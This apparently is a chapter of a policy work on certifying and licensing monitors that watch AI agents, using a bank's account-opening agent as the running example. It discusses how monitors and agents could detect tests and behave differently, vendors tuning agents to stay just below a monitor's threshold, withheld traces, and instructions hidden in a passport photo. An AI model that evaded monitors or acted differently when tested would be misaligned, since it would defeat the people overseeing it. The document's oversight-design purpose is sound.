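Gujarat, the Indian state that tested new rules for environmental auditors, later ran an experiment with continuous emissions monitors. The state pollution board required 318 coal-burning plants around the city of Surat to install them (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues 2025, *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*). The researchers then randomly assigned 162 plants to a new market in pollution permits. The other 156 stayed under the old rules, which let inspectors use the monitors' readings to choose which plants to visit, but not as evidence for a penalty.

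Plants in the market had to hold a permit for every kilogram of particulates they emitted. Each plant paid a deposit, 200,000 rupees for most, and the board deducted a fine from it for every kilogram without a permit. The board fined a couple of plants in the first period, which showed that it was serious about enforcement. Pessimistic figures replaced missing data, as under Part 75, and plants in the market sent in more complete data than plants outside it.

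The market plants emitted 20% to 30% less than the plants that had monitors alone. They held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas 66% of plants had met the old standards before the experiment. An earlier randomised trial found that installing monitors without changing the rules did not affect emissions.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. The market also let plants trade permits, and it limited the total weight of pollution instead of its concentration during an inspection. The overall limit turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the board tightened it further, from 280 tons a month to 170. The combined evidence is still strong that a certified, accurate monitor may change nothing if nobody can act on its readings. A state that certifies monitors for AI agents should also make the monitors' records admissible as evidence against the deployer.

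### Replacing the reference method

Anyone with the right instrument can measure the true concentration of sulphur dioxide, but no instrument can determine whether an agent's action was harmful. Harm also depends on context, since the same payment may be fine for one customer and fraudulent for another. And forgers change their methods once a monitor starts catching them, so last year's test is a poor predictor of how well the monitor will detect next year's forgeries.

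The best partial substitute is a test case that the tester created and so knows the answer to. If an official laboratory alters the photograph in a passport and submits the passport, it knows the passport is forged. But this method covers only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

Expert review can cover some of the rest. Specialists read a sample of real runs and decide which ones the monitor should have flagged. At least two should read each run separately, without knowing what the monitor did, and a third should settle disagreements. The formula used earlier for the similarity of two models' mistakes can also measure how much reviewers agree beyond chance. If each reviewer calls 10% of the runs harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, their score is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. A low score would mean the definition of harm is too vague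 to test a monitor against.

Errors in the answer key limit what a test can prove. If 3% of the cases that reviewers marked as harmful are really harmless, a perfect monitor will score only about 97% on those cases. A regulator that required 98% would reject it and might accept a worse monitor that happened to make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

AI monitors have no reference method, which strengthens the case for independent testing. Power plants can buy their own monitors and hire their own testers partly because anyone could repeat the measurement and get nearly the same answer. An AI monitor's test results depend much more on who wrote the test cases and judged the results, so neither the supplier nor the bank should do either. Which body should certify the monitor is a separate question.

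### A secret set of test cases

A certification test for the bank's monitor would mix harmful cases into many harmless runs and measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold the bank will use. The certificate should fix that threshold so the supplier can't raise it after the monitor passes.

The test needs its own version of the confidence term, so that a supplier is unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose the state wants to be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 95% of serious harm. It could require the monitor to catch all of 59 harmful cases, because a monitor that catches exactly 95% has only a 5% chance of doing so (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). But a monitor that catches 98% would pass this test only 30% of the time. With 500 cases and up to 16 misses allowed, it would pass about 97% of the time, and a monitor that catches exactly 95% would still almost always fail.

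If the state wants separate results for five kinds of harm, it needs 2,500 cases. At four hours of specialist work per case and $100 an hour, the set would cost $1 million. That is a lot for one supplier but not for a state, which can use the same set to test every supplier's monitor.

Suppliers must not see the test cases in advance, or they will train their monitors to recognise them. The tester should therefore run the monitor on its own computers, with no outside connection. This is harder if the monitor sends traces to a commercial model to judge, because the cases would end up on the model company's servers. The tester would then need a private copy of the model or, less securely, a contract that forbids the company from keeping the data.

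Even secret test cases leak, so the tester should replace perhaps a third of them each year and publish the retired ones, which would help suppliers improve their monitors. New cases also help the tester detect leaks. If a monitor catches 98% of the old cases but only 88% of equally difficult new ones, its supplier has probably seen the old ones or tuned the monitor to them.

A monitor could detect a careless test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. If half the cases were harmful, the monitor could infer from the unusual number of attacks that it was being tested, and flag more than it would in normal use. The tester should make harmful cases as rare as is practical, or restart the monitor before each case so that it has no memory of the others. An agent that detects a test may also produce unusually clean traces. Using traces from real work for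 the harmless cases avoids this.

### Planted cases in live traffic

A certificate describes how a monitor performed in a laboratory. To find out whether it still works at the bank, the certifying body can plant harmless test cases among the real applications, much as a power plant tests its emissions monitor with bottled gas every day.

In one such case, the body applies for an account through the bank's ordinary website, using an invented person's name and a forged passport that the state made for the test. The agent reads the application. By arrangement, the identity service returns a match so that its check doesn't stop the forgery first, and the agent asks to open the account. If the monitor holds the request and employee 118 receives the alert, the whole chain works. If the account opens, the body tells the bank to close it and records a miss.

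Several precautions keep the case harmless. The invented person needs a dummy credit file, so that no real person's record changes. The account must be unable to send or borrow money. A senior officer at the bank can use a sealed list of planted cases to stop an employee from reporting the applicant to the police. The names, times of day, internet addresses and image files must vary as much as real ones do, so that the supplier and the bank's ordinary staff don't recognise the cases.

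Planting an attack on the agent is less reliable. If the agent ignores instructions hidden in the passport photograph, it does nothing harmful and the tester learns nothing about the monitor. The tester can instead test the monitor directly by sending the gateway a scripted request as if the agent had made it, but must also supply a believable trace. Some harmful actions, such as a million-dollar payment or an attack on another company's servers, are too dangerous to plant in the live systems and should be tested in a copy of the bank's systems.

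One planted application per bank per day would add only 0.02% to the fifty banks' traffic and give 1,500 cases a month, enough to measure a detection rate of 95% to within about one percentage point. The result for any single bank would be much rougher, since 30 cases should produce one or two misses. Six or more misses at a bank in a month would be a good reason to investigate, because at a detection rate of 95% this should happen by chance at only one of the fifty banks every six months or so.

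Planted cases also allow a correction similar to the one for emissions monitors that read low. If the monitor catches 90% of the planted forgeries and 270 real ones in a month, the true number of real forgeries is probably about 300. This corrects the regulator's statistics but doesn't identify the 30 or so forgeries that the monitor missed. The estimate assumes that real forgeries are as easy to catch as planted ones, and the best forgers' work is probably harder to catch.

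### Recertification after a change

A power plant has to recertify its emissions monitor after any change to the monitor, or to the flow of gas through the plant, that could significantly affect the readings. An AI monitor similarly needs recertifying after a significant change to itself or to the agent it watches, since a monitor tuned to the agent's old model may miss more misbehavior when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies list the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met.

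The EPA's timetable would be far too slow for AI agent monitors. The notice, application and review periods add up to 186 days, and a vendor might replace its model twice in that time. The rule that an application is approved if the agency doesn't respond by the deadline would also be a poor one to copy, because an overworked agency would end up certifying monitors that nobody had examined.

Part 75 handles delay more usefully by letting a monitor that passes a quick calibration test supply data provisionally while the remaining tests go ahead. If the agency later disapproves the application, the provisional certification is void and the data from that period are invalid, according to the text from J. J. Keller.

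For the bank, the amount of testing could depend on the change. After a small edit to the agent's instructions, the certifying body could automatically run a few hundred test cases within the hour. After a change of model, a new tool or an update to the monitor itself, passing the same quick test would give the monitor a provisional certificate for perhaps two weeks, during which it would hold more actions than usual. The full test would follow, and if the monitor failed it, a certified monitor would reread every run from those two weeks and the bank would freeze any account that now looked suspicious.

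Vendors could abuse such a system by describing every change as small. The trace already records the versions of the model and the instructions, so the certifying body can compare these with the vendor's reports. It should also run the full test once a year, even if nobody reports a change, because the forgers will have changed their methods.

### A penalty for lost traces

An agent that stops whenever its log fails will lose few traces, but traces can still disappear between the bank and the monitor. Missing traces are easy to detect because every new account should have a matching one.

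The mildest of the EPA's substitutes for a missing hour is the average of the hours on either side. That is a reasonable estimate for pollution, which changes fairly smoothly, but it would be useless for agent runs. Harmful runs are rare and isolated, so a thousand harmless runs before and after a gap are almost no evidence about the run inside it. A bank that lost only 1% of its traces could hide every fraudulent account it had opened, so the limits on missing traces have to be much tighter than the EPA's. The table shows what they might look like for a bank with 5,000 applications a day.

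| Complete traces in the past 30 days | Most runs missing per day | Consequence (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | 5 | The bank's compliance staff recheck each application |
| 99% to 99.9% | 50 | An outside reviewer rechecks each one at the bank's expense, and the account stays frozen until then |
| 95% to 99% | 250 | The same, and the regulator counts each missing run as a missed harmful action when it calculates penalties |
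| Below 95% | No limit | The agent may not open accounts until the fault is fixed and the monitor has passed its test again |

A missing trace has to cost the bank more than the bank could gain by losing it. Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $3, which wouldn't discourage a bank from hiding an expensive mistake, but frozen accounts and penalties might.

The rule should apply whatever the cause of the loss. Surat's market treated all missing data alike, including gaps from power cuts, so the pollution board never had to prove that a plant had switched off its monitor on purpose. This can be hard on an honest operator. Part 75 softens it slightly by letting a plant use a milder figure if it can show that its pollution controls were working during the gap. A bank could get similar relief for an isolated loss. If the identity service's own records show a match for the applicant, and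 a second check of the passport finds nothing wrong, the bank could unfreeze her account the same day.

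## Licensing the firms that monitor and audit

Before a bank can rely on a certified monitor, someone has to decide which bodies may certify monitors and which firms may supply them. Someone also has to decide who may audit AI companies, and US lawmakers have so far worked almost entirely on auditors. Other industries have tried at least four approaches, which differ mainly in how much the government checks a firm before anyone relies on it.

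### Four ways to decide who is qualified

The lightest approach is to let makers certify themselves. Since December 2017, most long-distance truck drivers in the United States have had to record their hours with an electronic logging device connected to the engine. This simple monitor lets an inspector see whether a driver has exceeded 11 hours at the wheel after ten hours off duty. The maker tests its own device against a federal specification and registers it with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which for years listed devices without testing them first. The agency has since revoked dozens that did not meet the specification, and trucking companies usually get 60 days to replace a revoked device. In late 2025 it announced that it would check makers more strictly before listing their devices.

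Truck drivers can go back to paper logs while they wait for a replacement logging device, but a bank whose monitor lost its certificate would have to run its agent with a faulty monitor or switch the agent off. Inspectors can catch some bad logging devices at the roadside, for instance when the recorded hours don't match fuel receipts, but nobody can see what an AI monitor has missed. Self-certification is good enough for the gateway's identity rule, which anyone can test in an afternoon, but it is a poor way to approve a forgery detector.

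FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, relies on private assessors. A cloud company hires one to test its security, and a federal agency reads the results and decides whether to use the service. A separate body accredits the assessors after judging their competence and impartiality against an international standard. After approval, the cloud company monitors itself continuously by scanning its own systems for weaknesses, traditionally reporting the results every month, and brings an assessor back once a year for an independent audit.

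One FedRAMP assessment can serve every agency that wants the service, which would suit a monitor that fifty banks might use. But the cloud company picks and pays its assessor, as Gujarat's factories did with their environmental auditors. This is probably less dangerous in FedRAMP, because the agency reading the report is about to trust the service with its own data, whereas people whose names a bank's agent uses to open accounts without their permission never see an assessor's report.

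In the European Union, national authorities license private "notified bodies" to assess medical devices. A maker of breast implants, for example, needs a certificate from one before it can sell them. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system for years. It had announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence.

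The EU responded by requiring unannounced visits and making every notified body requalify under stricter rules. Only about 20 had done so when the new regulation took effect in May 2021. They could not handle all the devices waiting for new certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for existing devices to 2027 or 2028. A government that licenses monitoring firms strictly should expect a similar queue and plan for it.

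The remaining option is a government laboratory. An American company can't sell a mask as an approved N95 until the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has tested whether its filter stops at least 95% of test particles. NIOSH also buys approved masks on the open market and tests them again. NIOSH has no customers to please, but it depends on a budget. In April 2025 the US health department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, including people who approve respirators, though it later brought many of them back.

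A combination of a government laboratory and licensed private firms looks best for AI monitors. The laboratory could hold the secret test cases and certify each monitor, since it would have only a handful of products to test. The firms could supply the monitors and staff them around the clock, which a laboratory is badly suited to do. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious candidate for the laboratory.

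### California's two laws

California has adopted a light form of state licensing that covers only auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 deals with designating especially capable auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 deals with registering auditors in general.

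*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), as enacted, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), application requirements and suspension procedures. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

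In judging independence, the agency must consider whether the IVO depends in any way on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and whether that company controls its conclusions. The company may choose the IVO and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition is much too weak on its own, because an auditor with a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about AI auditors and urge the field to find other ways of paying them before it grows much further.

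SB 813 is also voluntary. It expressly does not require anyone who develops or uses AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, though an audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have created a commission to write safety standards and required IVOs to be able to determine whether a system needed "ongoing monitoring". The legislature dropped both provisions. It had also removed audit requirements from several earlier AI bills, including SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI (the most capable models).

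AB 1405 has more force, though it takes effect later. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registrants must describe the standards they use and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, and must keep their evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

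Registration does not show that an auditor is competent, because the agency doesn't have to test auditors before adding them to the registry, even though the law requires them to have competent staff. The scheme resembles the original list of truck logging devices in this respect. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which gives the large accounting firms an early advantage.

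The law's most useful rule for monitoring bars auditors from evaluating a system or control that they materially designed or operated, so a firm that ran the bank's monitor could not also audit it.

Running a monitor would not itself require registration, because a monitor reads the agent's actions, while a covered AI audit assesses the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. But if California required banks to have a monitor, the monitor would arguably become one of those controls, and whoever audited it would have to register.

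The registry may be expensive for small firms. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to carry out, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If that estimate still holds and 100 firms split the whole cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might deter a university group from registering.

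### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (May 2026) requires some developers to hire a third-party auditor each year to check whether they have followed the law and their own published safety framework. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

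No public body approves these auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But the developer is the first to judge whether a firm qualifies, so a developer that wants an easy audit can look for the least demanding firm that plausibly fits the description.

The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for an annual visit, but a live monitor could not work under them because it has to receive a copy of each action.

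Virginia ordered a study before deciding whether to legislate, with a report due in November 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would go further than any of these state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and it is still a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs. (An earlier draft gave that job to CAISI.)

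The bill requires two levels of outside checking, and only the higher one requires a licensed firm. A "large" developer has trained a model above the same computing threshold as in Illinois and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire a third party each year to check that it has followed its own safety framework, on much the same terms as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is adequate. Adequacy is much harder to judge than compliance, and the annual audit doesn't cover it, so a company can pass every year while following a bad framework.

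These thresholds cover some companies that Illinois's law does not, such as a heavily funded start-up with modest sales. But neither law would require audits of a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing.

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its methods for keeping them up to date, its staff and its subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Regulations would require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and check their staff for conflicts.

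The rules on losing a licence are the best part of the bill. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An IVO that stayed quiet to keep its business, as Gujarat's auditors did, could lose all of it. The rule might lead IVOs to recommend every fix they can think of to protect themselves, which would be a nuisance but less dangerous than staying quiet.

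The developer would still choose its IVO, however, and presumably pay it. The bill bans fees for the annual auditors that depend on the audit's result, but it leaves the rules for paying IVOs to later regulations.

IVOs would have a right to the information they need for "ongoing monitoring", a phrase the bill doesn't define. An IVO might take it to mean a continuous feed of the developer's agent traces, while a developer might take it to mean a monthly meeting. The fixed deadlines suggest something slower than live monitoring. An IVO must report at least every six months, and must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A forged bank account falls far below that threshold, and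 the bill puts its duties on developers, not on the banks that use their models.

It would at least cover a developer's internal use of its models, including tests like the ones from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

### Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

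Anthropic had seemed more open to licensing a few months earlier. Its June policy framework suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The framework also proposed paying evaluators from government money or a common pool, so that none would depend on a single developer. The pool addresses the main weakness of the other measures and matters more than the licence, as Gujarat's approved auditors showed.

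A reasonable argument against licensing for now is that nobody has shown which evaluation methods work best, and a licence based on today's methods could keep out a group with better ones. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting each applicant propose its own methods. Without licensing, though, a government cannot easily stop a careless evaluator from finding another client.

| Measure | Who decides which firms qualify | Who must hire one | Would it cover a live monitor? |
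|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | No, though an IVO could assess one |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register, and the agency can remove them | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | No, but auditing a monitor that California law required would probably count |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, under a general competence rule | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No |
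| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer, under a similar rule | Large frontier developers | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Under Secretary of Commerce | Very large frontier developers | Perhaps, if regulations define "ongoing monitoring" that way |
| Anthropic's bill | No licensing body | AI developers | Not in its reported terms |
| Virginia's study | Undecided | Nobody yet | Undecided |

None of these measures requires live monitoring by an outside firm or gives such a firm the power to hold an agent's action. A government that wanted to license monitoring firms could borrow the FRONTIER Act's application and revocation rules, but it would have to add duties that auditors don't have, such as having staff on duty at night to handle alerts and keeping the monitor running.

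### AI Assurance Levels

A licence permits a firm to assess a company, but anyone relying on the assessment also needs to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates for the upper levels assume heavy investment soon after January 2026, when they wrote.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape notice | Cost | Feasible |
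|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spends a few weeks or months testing one system, mostly from outside, and trusts most of what the company says | Differences between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's own tests, interviewing staff and confirming that the model on sale is the one examined | Secret systems, and problems outside the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
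| 3, high | Stays for years, may examine anything, and runs continuous automated monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Verifies continuously, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

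Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They compare level 4 to verifying arms control treaties, since it has to convince someone who assumes the company is trying to cheat.

At level 4, the top level, an auditor continuously verifies a company's claims about its models, computers and safety practices. The auditor might establish that the model inside the bank's agent is the one it examined, and that the model company has not left any runs out of its logs. This verification has a different purpose from live monitoring and would not stop the agent from accepting a forged passport.

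Monitors and audits would work well together, because a monitor that runs on the vendor's servers can't detect when the vendor withholds some of the agent's runs. A level 3 audit might expose this, and a level 4 audit should. The cost of an audit would be small for the companies that most need one. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million audit would add 0.15%. A bank, however, could not justify spending $5 million to check one agent.

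A government could grade monitors in a similar way. A monitor that receives only what the vendor chooses to send should get a low grade, however good its software is, and one that reads calls at the bank's own gateway should get a higher grade. The government could then require a minimum grade as well as a minimum detection rate in its tenders.

### Too few qualified people

In a letter on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing field, on which these laws depend, "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked both the standards and the resources for complex audits. The associations have an interest in delaying audits, but supporters of auditing share their concern. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small and note that many of these experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit.

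Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to grow, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the date is fixed, so developers will have to hire an auditor in 2028 whether or not enough good ones exist. The FRONTIER Act would instead tie the deadline to supply, requiring very large developers to retain an IVO within a year of the first licence going to one with room for a client. This avoids a requirement that developers can't meet, but the trigger should be more than one such IVO, or a single IVO could end up with every very large developer as its client and no competitors.

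Brundage and colleagues want to train academic researchers as auditors and let people without full credentials do limited technical work under a lead auditor. They also suggest accrediting people in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity. These ideas are sensible, but none is quick, because it takes years to train someone who can find a flaw that a laboratory's own staff have missed.

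The shortage is probably less serious for monitors of deployed agents. Thousands of people who have never worked at an AI laboratory know enough about fraud and banking rules to judge whether the bank's agent should have opened an account. The scarce experts would mainly write test cases and study new kinds of attack, and a central laboratory can share that work among all the suppliers.

Monitoring firms would also find it easier to stay financially independent. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it pays 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. To stay within a 10% limit, a firm needs at least ten clients of equal size, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. But if three monitoring firms divide fifty similar banks evenly, each bank provides only about 6% of its monitor's income.

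### Staff who change sides

An auditor who hopes to work for a company may not want to embarrass it. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. It also bars them from auditing work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, but the enacted law has no such waiting period.

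Financial auditing has had a serious case of a firm obtaining inside information from its regulator. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created after the collapse of Enron, inspects the auditors of listed US companies. Between 2015 and 2017 the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, from people who had left the board for KPMG and from one who hoped to. KPMG staff then revised some of the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

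The equivalent for AI monitors would be a leak of the secret test cases. Someone who leaves the testing laboratory for a monitor's supplier could tell the supplier which forgeries to expect. An employee who leaves the supplier for the agent's vendor might do even more damage, because she knows what the monitor tends to miss, and the vendor could tune its agent to stay just below the monitor's threshold. Waiting periods should therefore apply in both directions, with the longer wait for people who leave the monitoring side. Replacing test cases whenever someone with access to them resigns would also help, and would not depend on the person's honesty.

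Long waiting periods make the shortage worse, since the best candidates often come straight from an AI laboratory. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks while someone else leads the audit. This is a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor knows enough to disagree with the subcontractors, because otherwise the former employees are effectively in charge.

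### Capture of the licensing body

A licensing body can come to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Developers have far more money and expertise than any regulator, and California's law requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies. Licensed firms may also put pressure on the body, since they gain if it makes it hard for competitors to enter. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on barriers to entry and on how independent the IVOs are. These reports would make capture easier to detect, though they wouldn't prevent it.

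Politicians can capture a licensing body too. Under the FRONTIER Act, one official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would decide who could assess the largest AI companies. The bill provides for expert panels on particular risks, but they would only advise. An administration could license only assessors likely to fail a developer it was fighting with, or only lenient ones if it was friendly with the industry. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a plausible worry.

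Brundage and colleagues would give the job to a non-profit modelled on the accounting oversight board. Government would approve its standards, and many of its directors would come from outside both AI and auditing. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove directors. The SEC appoints the accounting board, a weakness in the model that they don't dwell on. The SEC removed William Duhnke as chair in June 2021, and his successor, Erica Williams, left at the SEC's request in July 2025, each time a few months after a new administration took office.

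An AI board would be better protected if its directors served fixed terms that don't end with an administration and could be removed only for misconduct, as far as US constitutional law allows. Publishing test results would also help. A licensing body will find it awkward to keep a supplier on its list if a laboratory has publicly reported that the supplier's monitor misses a third of forged passports.

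### Conflicting state rules

Companies that operate across the United States could face a different scheme in each state. TechNet objected to SB 813 partly for this reason, pointing to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, each with its own assumptions. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, has also argued that state rules could conflict.

The laws already contain some ways to avoid duplicate audits. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has undergone for a similar scheme. The Illinois amendment lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law, if that law requires equivalent outside audits. If other states copied these clauses, one good audit could satisfy all the states' requirements.

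The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers in relation to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois law as one the Act would preempt. Replacing state duties with a federal scheme is fair if the federal scheme works, but if the Under Secretary were slow to license IVOs, the largest developers would have none and the states could not require audits of their own.

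This conflict would largely not affect monitors of deployed agents because, according to the same summary, the bill preserves state rules on how businesses use AI and on what state governments buy. Illinois could still require a bank to have an independent monitor, and California could still require one in the contract for a welfare agency's agent. But fifty different state requirements would be as troublesome for monitors as for audits, since a supplier might need a separate certificate in each state. For banks, the simplest solution is for the federal banking regulators to recognise one certificate nationwide.

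## Assigning liability when a monitored agent does harm

A certified monitor from a licensed supplier will still let some fraud through, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose that over one weekend a fraud ring uses forged passports to open 90 accounts in strangers' names at the bank, each causing $2,000 in losses. The bank loses $60,000 of the $180,000 total on loans that nobody repays, and the strangers and other people the ring cheats lose the remaining $120,000.

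The monitor in this example can only send alerts. It may have read all 90 applications and flagged none, or sent alerts on Saturday morning that nobody at the bank read until Monday. Or the vendor may have updated the agent on Friday night in a way that stopped its requests from reaching the monitor. The table gives a rough answer on who is liable in each case under ordinary US law.

| Who may owe the victims | Monitor missed the ring | Bank ignored the alerts | Update cut off the monitor |
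|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Little, unless it knew the monitor was weak | The most, if it owed the strangers a duty of care | Some, for letting the agent run unmonitored |
| Vendor | Little, unless the agent was also faulty | Little | The most, if it gave no notice |
| Monitor's supplier | Something, if it knew of the weakness | Little, if the alerts reached the right desk | Some, for not noticing the silence |
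| Certifier | Perhaps something, if it skipped a required test | Nothing | Nothing, unless it knew of the update and did not act |
| State | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

### Reasonable care

Under the law of negligence, a company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm this causes, provided that it owed the victim a duty of care. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test of what is reasonable. A company should take a precaution if

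B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the harm.

A miss is not negligent in itself, because even a monitor that catches 95% of forgeries misses one in 20. But if the misses were unrelated, this monitor would have caught about 85 of the 90 forgeries, so the ring had probably found one weakness and used it repeatedly. Suppose the supplier already knew of the weakness from planted test cases, could have fixed it for $50,000, and estimated a 20% chance that a ring would exploit it at any given bank that year. The expected harm at one bank (P × L) is $36,000, less than the cost of the fix. But the supplier uses the same monitor at 17 banks, which raises the expected harm to $612,000, so leaving the weakness unfixed was negligent.

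A bank that ignored the alerts has little excuse, even if it argues that most flags are false. Its agent takes about 20,000 actions a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.05% produces about ten false flags a day, or about 20 over a normal weekend. That weekend there were about 110 flags, and somebody at the bank should have noticed the increase.

If the update cut off the monitor, all three companies made mistakes. The vendor gave no warning, the supplier did not notice that the requests had stopped, and the bank let a high-stakes agent keep working without its monitor. A court might put half the blame on the vendor, 30% on the bank and 20% on the supplier, which would come to $60,000, $36,000 and $24,000. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole amount from any one of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares. California applies this rule to financial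 losses but not to pain and suffering. The rule matters most when one of the companies is a start-up that can't pay.

A bank with no monitor can't necessarily defend itself by pointing out that other banks have none either. In 1928 two tugs with no working radio to receive weather forecasts lost their barges in a storm off the US east coast. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but in 1932 an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, held the tugs' owner liable because a radio was a cheap and effective precaution. The same argument for holding a bank liable is weaker until somebody has shown how well AI monitors work.

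The biggest obstacle for strangers suing a bank is showing that it owed them a duty of care. In 2003 South Carolina's supreme court rejected a man's claim against banks that had issued credit cards to an impostor in his name, because he was not their customer. But in 2007 a federal court in Tennessee let a similar claim go ahead. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. Strangers might therefore recover nothing even from a plainly careless bank. A statute giving them a claim would probably help them more than any rule written specially for AI.

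### Blaming the agent

Nobody can usefully sue the agent itself. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares AI agents with human agents the law has long dealt with, such as employees and brokers. He doubts that the usual ways of controlling people, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Liability therefore has to influence the companies that build and use the agents.

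Under California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

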